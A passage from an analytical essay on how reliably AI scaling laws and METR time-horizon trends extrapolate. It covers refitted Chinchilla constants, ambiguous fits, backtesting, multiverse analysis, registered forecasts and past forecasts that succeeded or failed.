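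Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate, inflating the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The 2022 fit also implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The refitted formula gives about 20.

Sun and Xiao (2026) showed in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* that the imprecision of reading losses from colours did not cause the replication's wide interval. They recovered 115 runs from the coordinates stored in a chart's file and refitted the formula. Their interval was about 0.045 wide, compared with the reported 0.001, and their central estimate was about 0.50. They could also reproduce a very narrow interval by starting every refit from the solution they had already found.

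The regularity held, though less precisely than originally stated. Sun and Xiao's result uses the same training runs, so it is not independent evidence for the law. Better support comes from the DeepMind team's other two methods, which also gave values near 0.5, and from later work at Google and DeepSeek. Both companies found that model size and data should grow roughly in proportion, although DeepSeek found that the best ratio depends on data quality.

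The lost precision matters less for choosing a model size than for some other purposes. When a forecaster extends the law to a thousand times as much computing power, an interval of 0.001 for a leaves the best model size uncertain by less than 1%, while an interval of 0.05 leaves it uncertain by a factor of about 1.4. A company can tolerate the larger uncertainty because the loss changes little near the best split. Gadre and colleagues found that models with 10, 40 or 80 tokens per parameter did about as well for their computing power as models with 20.

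### Fits that agree on small runs and diverge on large ones

Errors in the constants can also offset one another. If E is too high, a steeper curve can make up for it across the range that researchers have tested, but not beyond. Take two curves for the loss, with computing power C measured in multiples of the smallest run:

- Curve 1: L = 1.80 + 1.20·C^(−0.18)
- Curve 2: L = 1.70 + 1.30·C^(−0.1595)

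| Computing power | Loss on curve 1 | Loss on curve 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10 | 2.593 | 2.600 |
| 100 | 2.324 | 2.324 |
| 30,000 | 1.988 | 1.951 |

If the largest run is at 100, the curves never differ by more than about 0.3% in the tested range, a gap that noise could easily hide. At 300 times the largest run, they still differ by less than 2% in loss. But if curve 1 is right, a company would need 3.3 times as much computing power to reach the loss that curve 2 predicts there. Only on curve 2 could it ever get the loss down to 1.75, given enough computing power.

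Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found much larger differences in real data. They call this a Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman took from a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. They fitted the five-constant formula in the usual way to each of four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. They extrapolated all the fits to 300 times the largest run. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in the computing power needed for a given loss.

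If the computing power used in training runs quadruples every year, a 14-fold increase takes nearly two years and a 146-fold increase more than three and a half. But with the refitted constants for Chinchilla, 14 times as much computing power would lower that model's loss by only about 3%, and 146 times as much by less than 5%. The disagreement is therefore a much bigger problem for predicting when a model will reach a certain loss than for predicting the loss of a particular training run.

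Some of the spread comes from poor optimisation. The usual procedure missed the best fit for all four sets, with a fitting error 2% to 180% above the minimum. A more thorough search would rule out many of the rival fits, but not necessarily enough of them. On an artificial data set, two fits within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 74.6. The Akaike criterion cannot separate such fits either, since they all have the same number of constants.

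Sampling error adds to the uncertainty even when researchers optimise perfectly. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs each, the laws agreed near the data but gave very different values for E. This uncertainty can affect which model design looks better. The team compared two positions for a language model's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the model within a stable range. Fitting a separate E for each design implied that the older one would overtake the newer one beyond the sizes tested, while fitting a shared E kept the newer one ahead. The newer design performed better at the sizes tested, which is a safer basis for choosing than the extrapolated curves.

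### Bounds that cover every good fit

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose calculating the highest and lowest predictions that any good fit could make, rather than relying on one fit. Their method can guarantee these bounds because it eliminates whole regions of possible constants at once, whereas a search from many starting guesses might miss the most extreme fit.

They first rewrite the formula as

L = E + C₁·r₁^s₁ + C₂·r₂^s₂.

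Here r₁ = e^(−α) and r₂ = e^(−β). C₁ and C₂ are the size and data terms at the smallest N and D in the experiment, and s₁ and s₂ are the logarithms of the ratios of N and D to those smallest values. Because s₁ and s₂ are zero or more for every run in the experiment, raising any of the five constants E, C₁, C₂, r₁ and r₂ never lowers the predicted loss.

The researchers give each constant a range of values and call the set of ranges a box. Setting every constant to the bottom of its range gives the lowest prediction in the box, and setting every constant to the top gives the highest. If these predictions for one run are 2.4 and 2.5 but the measured loss was 2.6, every fit in the box misses that run by at least 0.1. Combining these minimum misses across all the runs gives a lower bound on the fitting error for the box. If this bound is higher than the error of the best fit found so far, the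 program discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the calculation.

The program first finds the smallest possible fitting error, to within a chosen tolerance. It then finds the upper bound by searching for the highest loss that an acceptable fit could predict for the larger model. At each step, it examines the box of parameter values with the highest possible prediction and discards any box that contains no acceptable fit. It stops when the box with the highest possible prediction contains only acceptable fits. It finds the lower bound by searching for the lowest loss in the same way.

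Such bounds are guarantees about the fits, within the range of constants the researchers searched. The next model's loss could still fall outside them, since the formula could be wrong or the runs could be noisy. The computation required also rises steeply with the number of constants. For a formula with three constants, each bound took less than a minute to compute. The five-constant formula required too much computation at the precision the researchers needed, so the factors of 14 to 146 come from an ordinary search. They carry no guarantee, and a complete search could only make them larger.

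### From loss to task scores

People care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so researchers often add a second step. They predict a larger model's loss from its size and data, and then predict its task performance from that loss. Gadre and colleagues used

error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL),

where ε, k and γ are constants estimated from smaller models. The error rate falls as the loss L falls. Any error in the first step carries over into the second, which adds errors of its own.

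*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks for which Gadre and colleagues had results. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend. Harsh scoring rules may explain some of the jumps, but they would not make a larger model perform worse.

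The 39% figure comes from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and on many of the tasks the smaller ones did little better than guessing. No method can find a trend in scores that are mostly luck, so the figure does not show that scaling laws would fail on most tasks for today's best models. But a forecaster who has only small models to study faces the same problem, and cannot tell from flat scores whether improvement will start later.

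The trend can also depend on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, but measuring loss on computer code made the models trained on C4 seem clearly better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training data appeared better. The models and their task scores were the same in each comparison.

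Changes to the experiment had similar effects. Ten of the tasks also appeared in another research project, and three of them showed a different trend there. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other. The projects used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On the reading test BoolQ, only one project showed a trend, because the other project's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it.

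### When long extrapolations have worked

Gadre and colleagues' predictions were much more accurate for averages across tasks than for single tasks. They trained 104 models on three text datasets and used the smaller ones to predict the performance of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Training that model took 20 times as much computing power as all the runs used for the prediction combined. The table shows the difference between the predicted and actual error rates as a percentage of the actual rate.

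| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

If the errors on the 17 tasks were independent and about equally large, averaging would shrink them roughly fourfold. That would not be enough to reduce misses like these to an error of 0.05%, so the best result was probably partly luck. When the researchers left the largest of the smaller models (1.4 billion parameters) out of the second step, the error in that prediction rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

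The 17 tasks were also a favourable selection. Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten points above chance, so they already knew that small models could make progress on them. This rule is sensible, but it excludes tasks on which large models might suddenly succeed.

An accurate average can also hide important differences, because it can improve smoothly with scale while the gaps between different kinds of test text widen or narrow. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models to track these gaps in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*.

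Predictions of loss have worked across larger increases in computing power. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model to within 0.7% from runs that used 300 times less computing power. In *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the Marin project, which develops language models openly, reports that it recorded a forecast before the largest run in Delphi, its set of models for studying scaling. That run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, and the forecast, which also used 300 times less computing power, came within 0.2% of the final loss. The team forecasts scores on benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and mathematics in two steps, but the 0.2% applies only to loss.

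With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a 0.2% error in loss is equivalent to an error of about 15% in computing power. Yet Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits could differ by a factor of at least 14 for four sets of runs, including Delphi. The team's forecast was therefore much better than the worst that a good fit to such data could have produced. One success can't show whether this was skill or luck, but together with Gadre and colleagues' result, it suggests that the usual fits do better than the full range of possible fits would imply.

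In each of these successes, the researchers predicted loss or an average over many tasks, knew how much data and computing power the larger model would use, and kept the training method nearly constant. Gadre and colleagues searched 435 small models for good settings before choosing four to scale up, and Marin's *About Delphi* describes a single recipe that sets each model's configuration from its computing budget.

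A forecast of the best models two or three years ahead rarely meets these conditions. Companies change their training data between generations and train their models further after the stage these laws describe. Lourie and colleagues expect models with the same loss to have the same capabilities only if their training data are the same. It is also hard to predict which changes will matter. When Gadre and colleagues trained models on English web text, their predictions of loss were often poor for code but reliable for German.

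## Testing a trend on data it was not fitted to

The Marin team recorded its forecast before the largest Delphi run, so nobody could have adjusted the formula to match the result. Most published AI trends lack this protection because analysts fit them to results they have already seen.

Several procedures test a trend more strictly. This section illustrates them with the claim that time horizons now double every three months, which is based on METR's January 2026 figure of one doubling every 89 days among models released since 2024.

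### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers distinguish results that a theory predicted from results it accommodated, which people used to build it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the outcomes and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 outcomes in advance, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both forecasts of the last toss fit the same 99 facts, but the second person seems much more trustworthy. Her chance of guessing all 99 by luck was 1 in 2⁹⁹, so she probably has a method that works.

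The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that a hypothesis gains no support merely from being proposed before its proposer has seen the data. People who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason for it, and Keynes held that this reason makes the hypothesis stronger.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that prediction has an advantage over fitting known data because it reduces the risk of fitting noise. In their example, Penny builds her theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before building hers. Annie may have fitted her theory to noise throughout the data, which Penny could not do with the data she had not used. But if we can see both theories and score how well each balances fit against simplicity, for example with the Akaike criterion, it no longer matters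 which data each scientist used. Penny's success is informative when we don't know how the two chose their theories. Readers of AI forecasts are often in that position, since a published chart rarely includes the curves its author tried and dropped.

In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), the philosopher John Worrall argues that whether evidence was known before or after a theory was proposed makes no difference to how strongly it supports the theory. His example is the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew about well before Einstein published general relativity. Worrall points out that serious commentators still count it among the theory's important successes.

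Worrall argues that if a theorist needed data to set an adjustable number in a theory, the data support that version of the theory only if something else supports its core. If growth is exponential, METR's results can set the doubling time at 89 days, but this does not show that growth is exponential. On Worrall's view, an old result that the forecaster did not need to fit the trend can test it as well as a new one. In practice, though, she has often seen the old result and may have chosen her curve with it in mind.

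Accommodation may even have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén (2025) argues for this in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his reason, data that came before the hypothesis are less likely to have been manipulated to suit it. This concern applies even to honest evaluators, who may know what a trend predicts for the next model when they decide how to count doubtful runs. That decision made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

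### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2014) focuses on error rather than timing. She holds that a good fit is not genuine evidence for a hypothesis if a fit that good would have been easy to get even if the hypothesis were false. A claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed that test had it been false.

The data used to form a claim can also test it, if the data would not fit the claim were it false. For example, a teacher can average her pupils' test scores and conclude that the class mean is 1,100, and a wrong mean would not match those same scores. Similarly, METR's results are good evidence that, apart from measurement error, time horizons doubled about every 89 days among the models METR measured. The claim that horizons now double every three months also covers models that do not exist yet, and the fit could not have exposed a mistake about those.

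Searching data for a pattern makes a test of that pattern on the same data less severe. Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely even if none of the experiences mattered. Hitchcock and Sober objected that she judged this case by a different definition of severity from the one she used for test averages. Mayo (2008) replied that both definitions express the same idea.

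The three-month claim has passed one test on new data. METR published the 89-day rate in January 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month, 73 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the 89-day rate predicts a horizon of 9 hours 26 minutes for Opus 4.6. The long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days predicts 6 hours 54 minutes. METR estimated 11 hours 59 minutes, which is closer to the 89-day prediction.

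This was a weak test. Suppose we agree in advance to accept whichever rate comes closer, and each horizon has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. We would then accept the 89-day rate 63% of the time if it were right and 37% of the time if the long-run rate were right. The actual error for Opus 4.6 was probably larger, which would bring both figures nearer to 50%.

### Backtesting

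A forecaster who cannot wait for new models can backtest, which means making forecasts from past dates as if the later results were unknown. The rolling-origin version repeats this from a series of dates:

1. Choose a date and set aside everything published after it.
2. Fit the trend to the remaining data, making choices such as the starting date afresh.
3. Forecast the next result and record the error.
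4. Move the date forward and repeat.
5. Do the same with a simple rival method and compare the average errors.

The forecaster cannot test the three-month rate this way, because METR estimated it from the same models the test would use. But the forecaster can test the general practice of relying on recent growth rather than the longer record. The table compares an extreme version of that practice, which extends the pace between the latest two models, with a method that extends the average pace since GPT-4.

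| Latest model at the time | Next model | Estimated horizon | Forecast from latest pace | Forecast from pace since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-5 | 214 min | 570 min | 200 min |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 370 min | 360 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 min | 420 min | 450 min |

Forecasts from the latest pace missed by 0.8 doublings on average, and those from the longer record missed by 0.3. Most of the difference comes from the first row, where the latest pace was based on two models released 51 days apart. Without that row, the average misses are 0.5 and 0.4 doublings. The backtest is a good reason not to extrapolate from two neighbouring models, but three forecasts are too few to show whether growth since 2024 is a better guide than growth since 2023.

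Even this backtest uses some hindsight, because METR re-estimated the older models in January 2026. A forecaster in April 2025 would not have had these figures. On the task suite METR used at that time, o3's horizon was 94 minutes, not 121. A strict backtest would use only the estimates available at each date.

### The random-walk error formula

The rival in the table is a random walk with drift. It assumes that the logarithm of the horizon, x, changes in each period by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates μ from the average of the last m steps and adds it h times to the latest value:

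forecast of x, h steps ahead = x_now + h · (x_now − x_(m steps ago))/m.

Her forecast can go wrong in two ways. The h future shocks add up to a variance of hK². Her estimate of the drift also has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by h multiplies that variance by h². The total variance is therefore

K²(h + h²/m).

With m = 5, the typical error is about 3.2K five steps ahead and 10K twenty steps ahead. The second term dominates far into the future, so a short record adds the most error to long forecasts.

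These figures assume that the forecaster knows K. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond show that estimating K from the same m steps multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). For m = 5, this raises the typical errors to about 4.5 and 14 times the estimated K.

They backtested the method on the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using six years of data, enough for five steps. The squared errors grew with how far ahead the forecast reached, roughly in line with the formula, but were about twice as large, apparently because good and bad years tended to come in runs. That brings the typical errors to roughly 6K and 20K.

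Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies was somewhat favourable. They began with 66 and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over their full records, which a forecaster at the earlier dates could not have known. They report, however, that the basic results changed little when they included or left out different data.

Their forecasts also improved as they lengthened the record from 4 steps to 16. If the drift had often changed, old data would have made the forecasts worse. For these technologies, a recent burst of progress was usually a poor reason to discard the longer record. AI could be an exception, but someone who fits a trend only to data from 2024 onward needs evidence that it is.

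The formula also shows how uncertain the three-month claim is over two years. Suppose a forecaster has eight quarters of data, with an average of one doubling per quarter, and estimates K at half a doubling. Her central forecast for the next eight quarters is eight more doublings, with a 95% range of about 3.3 to 12.7 after allowing for the estimated K. That range corresponds to average doubling times of 1.9 to 7.3 months, which still includes the old seven-month pace.

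A random walk treats each surprise as permanent, which suits costs better than time horizons. If Opus 4.6's estimate was too high because of lucky results on a few tasks, that luck will not carry over to the next model, but a random walk would start every later forecast from the inflated value. A fitted line spreads the error over all the models. It therefore makes sense to backtest both methods.

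### Placebo tests and power

An analyst can check how often her method finds an acceleration in data that contain none. She simulates series with steady growth, giving them the same release dates and measurement errors as the real models. Then she runs the whole analysis on each series, including the selection of record-setting models and any search for a starting date, and counts how often it reports faster growth.

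If an analyst picked out a bend by eye before testing it, the simulation must also search each artificial series for its most promising bend. Ho and colleagues used this kind of simulation to get their false-alarm rate of 38%.

Farmer and Lafond checked their error formula by generating an artificial cost history for each technology, running the full backtest on it, and repeating this many times. The real forecast errors were far larger than those in simulations with independent shocks, but close to those in simulations where shocks in neighbouring years were correlated. They had chosen the strength of that correlation to match the real errors, so some of the agreement comes from that choice. But they used a single value for all twenty forecast horizons, and it could easily have failed to fit the errors at all of them.

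The analyst also needs to know how often her test would miss a real change. The test's power is the chance that it detects a change of a given size. To estimate power, she adds a change of that size to the simulated series and counts how often the test detects it.

In a simple case, the formula for the standard error of a slope gives the power of the test. Suppose horizons had been doubling every seven months and the pace then changed. Suppose also that one record-setting model comes out each quarter and that each horizon estimate has an independent error of half a doubling. The table shows the chance that a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the change.

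| New doubling time | 3 models | 4 models | 5 models | 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 49% | 82% | 98% | over 99% |
| 5 months | 12% | 19% | 29% | 72% |
| 14 months | 15% | 25% | 39% | 87% |

A drop in the doubling time to three months would be fairly easy to detect within a year. A moderate acceleration, or a slowdown to half the old pace, would usually take longer to detect. After four models, the test would miss the slowdown three times out of four. Finding no significant change after one year is therefore not good evidence that the trend is intact, nor a reason to dismiss a five-month doubling time.

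These figures are optimistic because they assume that the analyst knows the old pace exactly, chose the date of the change in advance, and faces no random variation in progress itself. Searching for the date would require a stricter threshold, as with the break tests described earlier, which would lower the power further.

### Multiverse analysis

Analysts often have several defensible ways to estimate a trend but publish only one. In a multiverse analysis, they list the reasonable options at each stage, run every combination and report all the results. If the conclusion appears in only a few combinations, readers can see which choices it depends on. The psychologist Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced the name in 2016.

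METR's published rates give six doubling times, from 89 to 197 days, across three starting dates and two task suites. Only the rate since 2024 on the new suite is three months or shorter. But the claim should not be rejected just because most of the rates are slower. It concerns the current pace, so rates that start in 2019 are of little relevance, and METR considers the new suite better. The closest alternative is the rate since 2024 on the old suite, 109 days, so a careful version of the claim would be "every three to four months".

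More choices would widen the range. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the published estimates imply a doubling time of 62 days. If we use the lower estimate for Opus 4.6, based on private tasks, and leave Opus 4.5's unchanged, the doubling time is 170 days. A full analysis would apply the same restriction to every model and refit the trend.

METR came close to a multiverse analysis when it tried eleven other ways of fitting the relationship between task length and success. But it used them to recalculate only the horizons of individual models, not the growth rate. It also judged that task selection was a more important source of uncertainty than the analysis, and refitting cannot show how models would have done on long tasks that nobody has built.

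In a multiverse analysis, the share of combinations that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. Many combinations use nearly the same data, so they tend to agree, and an analyst can change the share by adding variants of one option. Listing the options before seeing the results makes the share harder to change in this way. Running more versions also doesn't add data, so all 48 versions of an analysis can be wrong if they rest on the same five models.

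### Registered forecasts

A forecaster can prevent later adjustments by publishing a dated forecast with all the rules for judging it. This matters for AI because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated its forecasters are. They also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

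To register the three-month claim, the forecaster would have to settle at least these details:

- Measure: METR's 50% horizon on a named version of the task suite, with a stated rule for runs that involve cheating.
- Models: the highest estimate for any model released to the public by a given date, with a rule for unreleased models and early versions.
- Interval: a range with a stated probability, wide enough to include measurement error.
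- Scoring: a rule for comparing the forecast with its rivals, including what happens if METR reports only a lower bound.

Without the last provision, the forecaster could count Claude Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours" as a success, while her critics could leave it out as unreliable.

Checking whether a result falls inside the interval is a crude way to score a forecast. Suppose two forecasters had registered predictions for Opus 4.6, one using the 89-day rate and the other the 196-day rate, and each had given an 80% interval from half to twice their central forecast. The intervals would have been about 4.7 to 18.9 hours and 3.5 to 13.8 hours. The published estimate of 12 hours lies inside both, so this check would score the two forecasts equally.

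The two forecasts differ in their logarithmic score, which is ln p, where p is the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual result. Forecasters score best on average by reporting what they believe, so exaggerating their confidence doesn't help. If both forecasts are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the result was 1.5 times as probable under the 89-day forecast. Someone who began with even odds should then give that forecast a probability of 60%.

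Waiting makes the test much stronger. A year after Opus 4.5, the 89-day doubling time predicts a horizon of about 93 hours and the 196-day doubling time about 19 hours, so one reasonably precise result could clearly favour one of them. But both predictions are above 16 hours, where METR considers its January suite unreliable, so the suite stopped giving reliable results before the predictions were far enough apart to test.

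Longer tasks solve only part of this problem, because changing the suite can change the measured growth rate. Forecasters should therefore specify, when they register a forecast, how they will connect the old suite to the new one, for example by testing several older models on both. Otherwise, they can wait until they see the results and choose whichever connection makes the forecast look better.

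### Evidence of a mechanism

With so few models, we cannot tell from statistics alone whether a three-month pace will last. Evidence about its causes can help because it need not come from the same few horizons. Companies' spending, the amount of training data and controlled experiments with training methods can all support or undermine a forecast before the next model arrives. As Keynes argued, a trend that people had independent reasons to expect is better supported than one that fits equally well but that nobody can explain.

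A mechanism can also show what would have to happen for a forecast to hold. In the earlier illustration, the horizon was proportional to Cᵏ with k = 0.86, so quadrupling computing power every year gave a doubling time of about seven months. Under the same assumptions, a three-month doubling time would require computing power to grow about 25-fold a year. A forecaster who predicts three-month doublings would need to explain what makes up the difference between fourfold and 25-fold growth.

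Fast-growing spending on reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the fast pace, since the method suits the software tasks that METR measures. But companies' total budgets will eventually limit that growth in spending, so evidence for this cause would make the three-month rate more credible for 2025 and less credible for 2028.

Explanations, like curves, are easy to fit afterwards. When growth sped up in 2024, people credited reasoning models. If it had slowed, they could have blamed a shortage of new training text or the cost of larger models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an older example. Chemists once believed that substances release a material called phlogiston when they burn. After experiments showed that some substances gain weight instead, defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. This accounted for the result but conflicted with everything else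 they knew about matter.

Karl Popper called a hypothesis ad hoc if people introduced it to explain a particular difficulty and could not test it independently. We can test the reasoning-model explanation independently, because it implies that models without reasoning should have stayed near the old trend. Epoch AI found that separate lines for the two kinds of model predicted best, which is some evidence for the explanation. However, Epoch already knew about the acceleration when it ran the comparison.

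The philosopher Eric Barnes argues that a successful prediction also supports the background beliefs that led someone to make it. For a forecast to provide this support, the forecaster has to state the mechanism along with the numbers. For example, she could predict that horizons will double every three months as long as spending on reinforcement learning grows tenfold a year, and every six months once that growth falls to fourfold. If spending growth falls to fourfold but horizons keep doubling every three months, her explanation is wrong even though the original trend has continued.

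## How extrapolated trends have turned out

Few AI forecasters have registered predictions with complete rules for judging them, but some published trends are now old enough to compare with later results.

### METR's trend after a year

In March 2025, METR estimated in the first version of its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that time horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019. The current version, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives 207 days. METR also noticed faster growth among the newest models, and the first version gave a doubling time of 104 days for models from 2024 alone.

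The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 and extends the long-run rate, the 104-day rate and a round four-month rate to later models.

| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 207-day doubling | 120-day doubling | 104-day doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 71 min | 81 min | 84 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 104 min | 155 min | 179 min | 214 min |
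| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 min | 290 min | 370 min | 320 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 3.2 h | 7.4 h | 10.0 h | 12.0 h |

Horizons kept growing, as METR had predicted, but all four models exceeded the forecasts based on the long-run rate. At that rate, no model would have reached 12 hours until March 2027, 13 months after Opus 4.6 came out. The forecast for Opus 4.6 was 3.2 hours, well below even the bottom of its wide 95% interval, which was 5.3 hours in the version of METR's data that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* used in October 2026.

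An error in the starting point could explain part of the miss. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of METR's interval, the long-run rate gives 5.6 hours for Opus 4.6. A wrong starting point would make every forecast too low by the same factor, but the shortfall grew from 0.8 doublings for o3 to 1.9 for Opus 4.6. This suggests the rate was wrong for this period.

METR also made a looser prediction that held up. In the post announcing *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, it was fairly confident that the length of tasks AI can complete would double one to four times a year. The actual pace from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 was 3.8 doublings a year. But the predicted range allowed task lengths anywhere from 1.9 to 14 hours, so the prediction was easy to meet.

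METR's central date for month-long tasks was late 2029 in the first version and mid-2029 in the current one. That forecast can't be checked yet, but the date looks too late. Even if growth after Opus 4.6 slowed back to one doubling every 207 days, horizons would reach 167 hours, METR's figure for a working month, in April 2028. Starting from the lower bound of the interval for Opus 4.6 would move the date only to December 2028.

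Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* describes a similar mistake by a forecaster who works at METR. In January 2026, the forecaster's median for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours, and the forecaster had added a few in case the recent speed-up was real. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the forecaster raised the guess to more than 100 hours. The second-hand figure from September for GPT-6 Astra, about a work week, is above the January median but well below the new guess.

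Another long-run trend proved too slow within months. Researchers had measured how long a task models can complete without a chain of thought, that is, without first writing out any reasoning. Their median forecast, based on models from 2019 to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all. Their fit then gave 19 minutes, compared with 2.5 hours without the imaginary benchmarks. Dropping the saturated benchmarks instead gave 9 minutes. All three figures are above 7 minutes, but they differ too much to show how far the forecast missed.

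### Why one success does not vindicate short records

The trend in METR's 2024 data predicted Opus 4.6 better than its six-year trend did, although METR had warned against relying on the 2024 data. In the first version, METR called the gap between the two trends' rates "difficult to distinguish from noise" and noted that only six models covered 2024 and early 2025. In an early analysis that left out the shortest tasks, the 2024 models gave a doubling time of about three months. METR concluded that any extrapolation "would not be robust".

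That caution was reasonable. Suppose the horizon had always doubled every 207 days, and six models came out at even intervals over a year, each with an independent measurement error of half a doubling. In 95% of cases, a line fitted to those six would give a doubling time between 4 and 20 months. Forecasts for a year later would then range from 1.5 to 7.6 times the current horizon, when the correct figure was 3.4 times. A forecaster who always used the latest year of data would therefore keep finding accelerations and slowdowns that had not happened. Errors that several models share would narrow the range, but by an unknown amount.

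A short record helps when the pace has changed by more than this noise. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, horizons doubled about two more times a year than the long-run rate implied, a difference of more than three times the standard error in the example. Most changes in pace will be smaller, and for those the longer record may predict better, even though it is slightly out of date.

The four results in the table also count as roughly one success, because they all follow the same change in pace and METR measured all the models on the same tasks. In the earlier backtests, by contrast, longer records usually gave better forecasts, both for time horizons and for the costs of 53 technologies.

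METR's estimate from its short record was unstable. The current version of the paper gives a doubling time of 143 days for the 2024 models instead of 104, which lowers the forecast for Opus 4.6 from 10 hours to 5.4. Both forecasts are more accurate than the long-run one, but which is closer depends on which estimate of Opus 4.6 is right. METR (2026) also reported a lower estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes from private tasks, which would favour a doubling time of about four months.

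The faster rate had a better argument behind it than its fit to six models. METR suggested in 2025 that companies had begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions, rewarding them for successful outcomes. It expected this to speed up growth but warned that the gains could be a one-time boost. A forecaster convinced by this explanation had reason to discard the older data, but also to watch for the boost to run out.

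### A computing trend that ended

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute* for OpenAI. They found that the computing power used in AI training had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* recounts. The amount grew about 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017.

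Training compute did not keep growing at that pace. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, needed only about twice as much computing power to train as AlphaGo Zero. At the old rate, the largest training runs would have grown about 500-fold between the two systems. In its March 2025 paper, METR put the doubling time of training compute at 6 to 10 months.

Part of the difference may come from the 2018 record ending with AlphaGo Zero, which used an unusually large amount of computing power and would have made the trend too steep. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the doubling time from AlexNet would still have been about 4.1 months if AlphaGo Zero had used a tenth as much.

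The cost made a slowdown predictable. Suppose that the largest run cost $1 million in 2018 and that a dollar bought twice as much computing power every two years. To keep doubling the computing power of the largest run every 3.4 months, companies would have had to multiply their spending on it by about eight each year, reaching $36 billion by 2023 and $2.4 trillion by 2025. A forecaster in 2018 could not have known exactly when companies would stop keeping up, but could have used this arithmetic to rule out another decade at the same rate.

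Rapid AI progress continued after the 3.4-month trend ended. Training runs kept growing, though more slowly, and time horizons rose exponentially from 2019 onwards.

### Plateaus that people called too early

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded with a post titled *CONFIRMED: LLMs have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns*. That month, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

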